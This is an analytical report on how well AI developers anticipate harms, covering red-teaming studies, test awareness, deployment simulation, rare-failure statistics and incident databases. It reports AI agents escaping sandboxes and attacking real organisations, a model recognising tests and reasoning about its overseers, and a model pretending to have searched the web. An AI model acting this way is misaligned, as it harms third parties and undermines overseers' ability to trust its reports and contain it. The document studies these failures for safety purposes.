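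Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had overruled testers who were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update. The decision to shelve Astra deserves credit, even though a count of incidents leaves out any harms it prevented. But cancelling a release protects people only from the released model. It doesn't make testing or training safer, and the Hugging Face attack, the three break-ins by Claude and the September escape all happened at those stages.

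### Whether the developers had foreseen these harms

The table scores the main cases by the same strict rule as before, from level 1 (named) to level 5 (acted on).

| Harm | What the developer had done beforehand | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview takes down other people's evaluations and leaks internal material | Ran a 24-hour review for dangerous behaviour, which missed the problem | 3 |
| An OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox and reaches outside systems | Designed the sandbox to prevent this and tested it | 3 |
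| Hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinate an attack | Reported attempts to enlist another copy of a model, a loose match | 0 or 1 |
| Claude attacks real organisations during a test | Described reckless actions and escapes, but didn't verify that the test was offline | 2 |
| An OpenAI agent uses an outside chatbot in September | Described earlier escapes, tested new safeguards, gave no expected rate | 3 |

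The scores for single agents support the view that developers knew about this kind of harm and failed to contain it. OpenAI's technical report lists uncontrolled access to outside networks among the risks its sandbox was supposed to address. Mowshowitz, writing about the GitHub incident, argued that none of the behaviour was really unexpected, since AI safety writers had long predicted that systems would pursue a task beyond their instructions. He also thought better monitoring would catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. The safety writers' prediction was very general, though, and OpenAI couldn't have used it to identify which test to stop.

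Some of OpenAI's staff had also warned executives and the board about weak internal security, according to five people cited by Reuters (Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, in Romanian). Among other things, they complained that researchers often changed testing tools without a thorough security check. But they seem to have worried mainly that employees or outsiders would obtain confidential information, so their warnings are only weak evidence that anyone expected the company's own agents to attack other organisations.

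The scale and form of the Hugging Face attack are much harder to find in earlier documents. The GPT-5.6 card's finding that the model couldn't complete attacks on well-defended targets may have been accurate, but it didn't cover hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries, most of them running on a different model. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, called the attack an "absolutely wild incident" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Because hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were, an expert's admission of surprise is fairly good evidence that the attack wasn't obvious beforehand.

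OpenAI can more plausibly say it was surprised by what happened before late May than by what happened in July. Its staff saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet about six weeks before the agents set up the board they used for the attack. Staff may not have imagined an attack by 700 agents, but they didn't need to imagine one to stop the tests and find out why isolated agents were communicating. The scale of the attacks does very little to explain why Anthropic didn't prevent its three incidents. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and checking the internet connection beforehand could have prevented the break-ins.

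It is still unclear who at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and June, and why the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI says it is reviewing how it responded to the early signs, and California's lawsuit may reveal the internal records.

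## Why tests miss harms, and how well their frequency can be predicted

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour, and OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. Developers could avoid some failures like these with better tests. They could also try to predict how often a new model will misbehave in ways they already know about, as OpenAI began doing in 2026.

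### Tests that cover too little

Red-teamers often work from a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. These prompts can reveal only the kinds of harm their makers thought to include. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such sets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through endless possible prompts for ones that get past a model's safeguards. Nineteen tested only single prompts and replies, which would miss harm that builds up over weeks. Only three of the 22 worked in industry, so developers' own red teams may work differently.

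In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note that most testing is in English, and argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people and systems around it. Anthropic could not have learned by prompting Claude that the test environment from which Claude broke into three real organisations was connected to the internet.

Even a test set that covers the right harm can misrepresent how common it is. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these results with the models' behavior in actual use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe help with violent crime more often than GPT-5 on the Challenging Prompts (4.1% compared with 1.8%), but less often in actual use (19.7 compared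 with 35.2 per 100,000 replies). For extremism, GPT-5 and its three successors all had a failure rate of 0% on the Challenging Prompts, so the test couldn't detect that the failure rate in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

Prompts taken from past failures still help prevent repeats. After its long-running model escaped a sandbox, OpenAI built tests from the model's failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. But a test made from old failures is much less likely to reveal a new kind of failure.

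### How instructions change what red-teamers find

Red-teamers also depend on their instructions, which the developer often writes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions amounted to "make the AI behave badly", while others ran to more than 500 words or listed detailed categories of harm.

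Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of such differences using five instruction texts from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each text for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They also varied how precisely the text named the harm. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

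This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an attacking model wrote 100 prompts and tried each one on five openly available models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. The attacking model, its method and its settings stayed the same throughout. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
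| Examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| How precisely they name the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% medium, 17.3% narrow |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples gave the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas definitions may have triggered refusals. Narrow instructions worked best for psychological harm but worst for physical harm and autonomy. On GLM-5.2, the largest model they attacked, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but 5.3% succeeded when the instructions named a specific harm such as making ricin. A developer who tested this model only with the narrow instructions would underestimate how often it fails on broader requests.

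Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, while changing the model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, close to the study's average, these shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm testers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they tested. Part of the variation between kinds of harm may reflect real strengths and weaknesses of the models, though, since a model can be better at refusing requests about poisons than requests about manipulation.

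The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for the kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues compared texts that already had examples with texts that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples. With only five original texts, some other difference could explain the gap. No people took part in the study, although the main patterns held when the researchers used a more capable proprietary model as the attacker and as the target. The study also counted successful attacks rather than distinct kinds of harm, so a red team that imitates an example may succeed more often but keep finding the same flaw.

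### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use. They showed a fresh copy of the model a full transcript and asked which of the two it came from. It classified 98.9–100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

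Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how people were overseeing it, which the researchers call "metagaming", in 62–76% of samples from those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These figures count only the reasoning that the model wrote down. A dishonest model could look safe if it recognises that its honesty is being tested, whereas recognising a maths exam probably wouldn't distort its score much.

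### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Many of these problems arise because testers invent or select the prompts. OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real conversations that people held with an earlier one. The company announced the method in June 2026, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams and colleagues published a fuller account in July. The method has five steps:

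1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the method of counting each kind, and use the rates in the simulated replies as forecasts.
5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

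The last step checks whether the developer missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether it correctly predicted which kinds would become more or less common, and how close its predicted rates were to the actual ones. The method can take a harm to level 4 of the five levels of foresight, meaning that the harm was given a predicted frequency. None of the misuse cases reached that level.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered forbidden or dangerous content, such as harassment, help with self-harm and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing facts or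 claiming to have finished a task.

The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and all use through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These exclusions protect users' privacy, but people who are planning a fraud or are ashamed of what they want to discuss may be more likely to use temporary chats. The main results are therefore weak evidence about the most secretive users and about the agents that break into other people's systems.

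### How good the forecasts were

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common, which is easier than predicting its exact rate. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those without difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases.

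Thirteen cases is a small sample, and in the three that involve extremism, the difficult prompts showed 0% every time and so predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation would be right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's lead also shrinks when smaller changes count, because it is then right in 20 cases out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16. Most of these predictions are retrospective, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when it simulated them.

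Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of categories and releases. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the outcomes. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast can have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

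The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

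The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because it anticipated that the rate would roughly triple from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A forecast of no change would have missed this increase, but it would have been closer than the simulation for the last three behaviours in the table.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about 66% of the time. The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few categories largely determined the result. The simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category were excluded, but would have been much further behind if the category for lying about tools were excluded.

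Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is encouraging for a developer who mainly wants warning of large changes. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large increase can't yet be sure whether the model has become worse or the simulation is wrong.

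The simulation's largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. A forum post by Jayjader quotes what appears to be an OpenAI text attributing it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

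To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations matched those in real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, and they suspect the main reason was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, but only another release can show whether the fix works that well.

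The simulation was better at finding calculator hacking than at predicting its frequency. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations, and one case is too few to show a trend. It was also easy to find because it was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

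### The update made after GPT-5.4's release

OpenAI first registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before releasing the model. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures for the alternative methods. Both corrections made the simulation compare less favorably with those methods.

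| Version | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

By the usual standard for evidence of a real difference, a p-value below 0.05, the forecasts OpenAI made entirely before release beat neither alternative. The final version narrowly beats the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. In its June announcement, OpenAI said it had registered its GPT-5.4 predictions in advance but didn't mention the April update. The update was a reasonable way to test a better version of the method, but a forecast from April couldn't have helped OpenAI decide whether to release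 the model in March.

### What old conversations can't show

Deployment simulation largely avoids the obvious clues that give conventional tests away. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and mistook almost the same share of real ones for tests. According to a reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

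The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model is better at hacking, it may attract hackers who did not use the old one. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they differed between models. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error this causes.

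The simulation also produces only one new reply per conversation. Simulating several brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but it might help with emotional reliance, which can take months to develop and occurred at about three times the forecast rate.

Agents are harder to simulate because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools, for example by making up the response to a command. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a separate model a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of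 the time when the imitating model lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. An outside auditor who can't see OpenAI's private conversations could therefore use public ones to get a rough estimate without the company's permission, at least for ordinary chat.

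### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A random sample will usually miss very rare failures, however realistic it is. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of 10 million. A developer that simulates 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing this failure even once, and would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. But if people held 100 million conversations with the model each day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

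The same problem affects a clean result on a conventional test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so a clean result is informative. It is much less informative for rarer failures. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the reader should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. When a reader is comparing one failure rate with another half as high, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results wouldn't halve the odds of the higher rate.

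An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In Kaur's example, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If the attack is tried once and doesn't work, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, assuming an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 such prompts and a safe one on one in 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to know how well an attack works on safe and unsafe models before using it as evidence. An attack that works on nearly every model provides little evidence either way.

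Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small, openly available models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely words. With some randomness and 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

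Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical technique called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. This version produces harmful answers much more often. They then correct for the change by giving each harmful answer less weight if the original model would have been less likely to produce it:

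estimated risk = average of (h × p ÷ q)

Here h is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that exact answer with probability p, and the unsafe version gives it with probability q.

Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version once in ten. In 100 tries, the unsafe version will produce about ten harmful answers. If each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model, each counts as 0.001. The estimate is then 10 × 0.001 ÷ 100, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate. Testing the original model 100 times would probably produce no harmful answers. In the researchers' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to match its results.

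The method also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a question's wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing the original wording alone would have been very misleading.

Angell and colleagues used the statistics of extreme values to predict risks from questions they hadn't tested. If one question in 1,000 has a risk above some level, the chance that a batch of 1,000 new questions includes at least one such question is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. They tested the approach on 7,725 reworded questions, using 30% of them to forecast the worst risks among the rest, and the forecasts were reliable.

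Importance sampling has only been tried here on small models that answer a single question without reasoning first, and it requires access to the model's weights. It also needs a judge that recognises the harm, so somebody must already have thought of it. Deployment simulation can reveal a behaviour that nobody had imagined, but only if it is fairly common. Both methods could easily miss a rare harm that nobody has imagined.

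### From the rate of a behaviour to the harm it does

Even with a perfect forecast of how often a model misbehaves, a developer couldn't estimate how much harm to expect without also knowing how many replies the model gives, how likely each bad reply is to hurt someone, and how serious the harm would be.

In actual use, GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain in 246.8 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide in 3.7. In 100 million replies, that would be about 247,000 cases of false certainty and 3,700 of unsafe help. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 100,000 cases of false certainty and one in 500 cases of unsafe help led to a serious injury. False certainty would then injure about two people and unsafe help about seven, although false certainty was nearly 70 times as common.

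Total harm can also grow while its rate falls. In the case study of chatbots and self-harm, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 5.1 to 3.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the total number of replies had doubled, the number of unsafe ones would still have risen by about 45%.

The size of a forecasting error is also a poor guide to its importance. OpenAI underestimated how often calculator hacking occurred by a factor of 21 and how often emotional reliance occurred by a factor of three, but the smaller error could easily matter more. A user who gets a correct sum from a model that pretended to search the web may lose only some justified trust, while a user whom the model encourages to depend on it may lose touch with friends.

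## What share of recorded harms was anticipated, and whether it is rising

No published study appears to have measured what share of the harms from frontier models were anticipated in their developers' system cards, although comparing outcomes with earlier risk analyses is a normal part of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes "post-deployment assessment" as comparing real-world outcomes with those analyses, and notes that the EU's Code of Practice and a profile from the US standards institute NIST both call for monitoring after release. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes close to this, but it counts kinds of misbehaviour in chats rather than harm to people.

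The closest evidence on actual harms comes from studies of other documents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched individual incidents with earlier warnings in investor filings, and found that companies had disclosed the same type of risk beforehand in 45% of cases. Rao and colleagues used model cards, which are more like system cards, but they compared totals instead of matching individual incidents.

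### Model cards compared with incidents

In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face and found 64,116 with a section on risks, limitations, misuse or something similar. They had GPT-4o extract every risk these sections mentioned and sort the risks into seven categories. This gave 37,401 mentions, including many copies. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

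| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
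| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 69.6% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical faults, which made up 82% of their mentions but only 51% of incidents. Malicious use was the most under-mentioned category relative to its share of incidents, and most of that gap was in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (2.4% of mentions, 14.7% of incidents). Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find such harms hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Even a relevant mention could be too vague to help. For example, the developers of one text-to-video model warned in its card that it "outputs realistic faces", but did not explain that these could be used for fraud.

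The last column of the table sums to about 70%, which is the overlap between the two distributions. It would be 100% if developers had divided their attention among the categories in the same proportions as the incidents. The overlap is almost the same (69%) with the study's 20 narrower kinds of risk in place of the seven categories, because within a category developers nearly always mentioned every kind too often or every kind too rarely.

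The 70% measures how closely the mix of risk categories matches the mix of harm categories, so it can be higher or lower than the share of harms that developers foresaw. Suppose a card lists nine risks of bias and one of fraud, and the model later causes one case of bias and nine of fraud. The overlap is 20%, although the card included the category of every harm. If a card lists only bias against women in job adverts, and the model later gives worse medical advice to black patients, the overlap is 100% because both count as bias, even though the developer had not thought of medical advice.

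The warnings and the incidents also mostly concern different systems. The database includes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. People who share language models on Hugging Face had no reason to warn about either incident. Rao and colleagues didn't check whether each warning came before the harm, so some of the warnings may have been written after the incidents were in the news.

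### Why these cards can't stand for system cards

Rao and colleagues found no substantive risk information in 54,448 of the 64,116 risk sections. In 52,983 of those 54,448, the developer had left Hugging Face's template text in place. All 37,401 mentions came from the other 9,668 cards. A frontier system card, by contrast, can run to hundreds of pages and reports the results of tests.

Frontier developers also worry about different things. Their cards give so much space to weapons, hacking and propaganda that malicious use would surely make up much more than 4% of the risks in them. But these developers may neglect fraud too, since the GPT-4 card didn't list it as a separate risk area.

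Academic researchers did slightly better than the Hugging Face developers by the same measure. Rao and colleagues also had the categories of 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks, and the overlap between these and the incidents is about 77%. Malicious use made up 17% of the researchers' risks, which is much closer to its share of incidents than the developers' figure was. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks but under 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues don't regard this mismatch as a mistake, because such harms take longer to appear and seldom make a news story. If they are right, part of the mismatch arises because the incident record undercounts these harms.

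### How the recorded harms came about

A developer can be expected to anticipate only some of the harms in an incident database. Three studies have sorted incidents by cause, which helps show how many a better system card could have covered.

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, two researchers manually reviewed the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and kept 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They trained on a tenth of these, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, then tested them on a random sample of 200. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents that harmed, or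 plausibly could have harmed, someone under 18.

| Study | Incidents covered | Causes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* | 499, generative AI only | How people used the system 301 (60%), including malicious use 198 (40%); development and testing 118 (24%); design 112 (22%); release 9 (2%) |
| Hoffmann | 200, any kind of AI | AI failures 89 (45%); either misuse or a system built to do harm, unclear which, 48 (24%) |
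| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, any kind of AI, involving children | Deployment and governance 779 (59%); misuse and abuse 297 (22%); model behaviour 196 (15%); privacy and data handling 59 (4%) |

The first two studies allowed more than one cause per incident, while Jiao and colleagues recorded only the most immediate one.

Malicious use was the most common single cause in the generative AI study, whereas failures were the most common in Hoffmann's. The difference is largely due to the systems involved. Hoffmann's sample comes from a database with many driver-assistance crashes and facial recognition errors, while the generative AI study includes many deepfakes. In 280 of its 499 incidents, the system produced images, video, audio or a mix of formats. Malicious use was the leading cause for all of these formats, but text systems often failed by making things up. When the researchers could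 identify the tool behind a sexual deepfake, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. The makers of a frontier chatbot could not have prevented those cases by testing their own model, so a fair measure of their foresight would exclude them.

In the generative AI study, coders applied the label "unanticipated use" to six of the 499 incidents. The label covers cases where a developer failed to foresee a plausible use of its system. The count doesn't show that developers foresaw the other 99%, because the coders were reading public reports and had no access to developers' internal risk lists. They also had a separate label for malicious use, whether or not the developer had expected it.

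Hoffmann's figure would suggest the opposite. In her sample, 45% of incidents involved AI failures, which she describes as behaviour that developers, deployers and users generally don't expect. But she didn't establish, incident by incident, that the failures were unexpected. The category includes crashes involving driver-assistance systems, a danger Tesla had described to its investors.

### Harms that depend on where people use a system

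Jiao and colleagues argue that testing a model isn't enough to anticipate the harms most often documented for children, because so many arise from how companies and institutions deploy it. In one of their cases, from 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A careful developer could have published an accurate rate for such false alarms without learning that the school would send armed officers before a person had checked the image.

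Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for damage that a working system does because of its setting. In 2016, Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire from its sound. A later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day and that officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Testing whether ShotSpotter could recognise a gunshot would not have revealed the delay, but someone who knew how many officers were on duty might have predicted it.

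The argument is weaker for some of the other cases that Jiao and colleagues classify under deployment. The largest group is 398 incidents that violated "contextual norms". Their example is Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester could have quickly found this by registering such an account. Jiao and colleagues didn't check which tests the systems in their collection had passed, so the study can't show how often a system passed a safety benchmark but was unsafe in practice.

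Jiao and colleagues' counts are also less certain than the size of their collection suggests. When two coders classified the causes of incidents, their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on causes as provisional. About 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which the generative AI study excluded because its entries are selected by software rather than people.

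Many of the people harmed had never used the system, and in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* they were the majority. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. Safety tests usually check a model's output. To anticipate harm to third parties, developers must also consider what users will do with that output and to whom.

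### The trend at each level of foresight

No one has measured what share of recorded harms from frontier models was anticipated, so it is not known whether that share is rising. One can track over time how much developers write down and test, which differs between the five levels of foresight.

At level 1 (named), the only count over a long period is for Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues compared their collection of model cards with one from October 2022 and found that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. The share with substantive risk information, which excludes empty sections, fell much more steeply, from either 13% or 16% in 2022, depending on which of the paper's two totals for that year is correct, to about 2% in 2024. Malicious use quadrupled as a share of the distinct risks in the cards, but only to about 4%.

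The share of cards with a risk section could have fallen without any developer becoming more careless, because the number of cards grew from about 32,000 to 461,000 and the people writing them changed. Suppose companies publish 10,000 cards, half of them with a risk section, and hobbyists publish 20,000 with none. The overall share is 17%. If the hobbyists then publish another 6,000, it falls to 14%. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer cards describe adapted versions of existing models and reuse the original text.

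Frontier developers seem to list more risks than they used to. OpenAI named four malicious uses for GPT-2 in 2019 and covered 12 areas of risk for GPT-4 in 2023. But GPT-4 could also do much more harm than GPT-2, so the longer list doesn't necessarily cover a larger share of the harms that occurred.

There seems to be no count over time for level 2 (described). The EU's Code has probably led companies to write more risk scenarios, but nobody seems to have checked those scenarios against later harms.

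Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on level 3 (tested for) in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined what developers published with 186 models and scored each report on seven subjects. A report got 0 for nothing on a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them. The table combines their quarterly averages into yearly ones, weighting each model equally.

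| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Average of all seven subjects | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The average halved in three years, with most of the drop coming before 2024. A changing mix of developers could explain some of this, as it could on Hugging Face, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reports by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

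The average then rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, reversing the earlier decline, and the score for bias more than tripled. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so the rise could be chance or the start of a recovery. The data end with that quarter, before most of the models discussed in earlier sections were released.

These scores measure what developers published, which may be less than what they tested. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. A company that stops publishing a test it still runs will get a lower score, even if it anticipates just as many harms as before.

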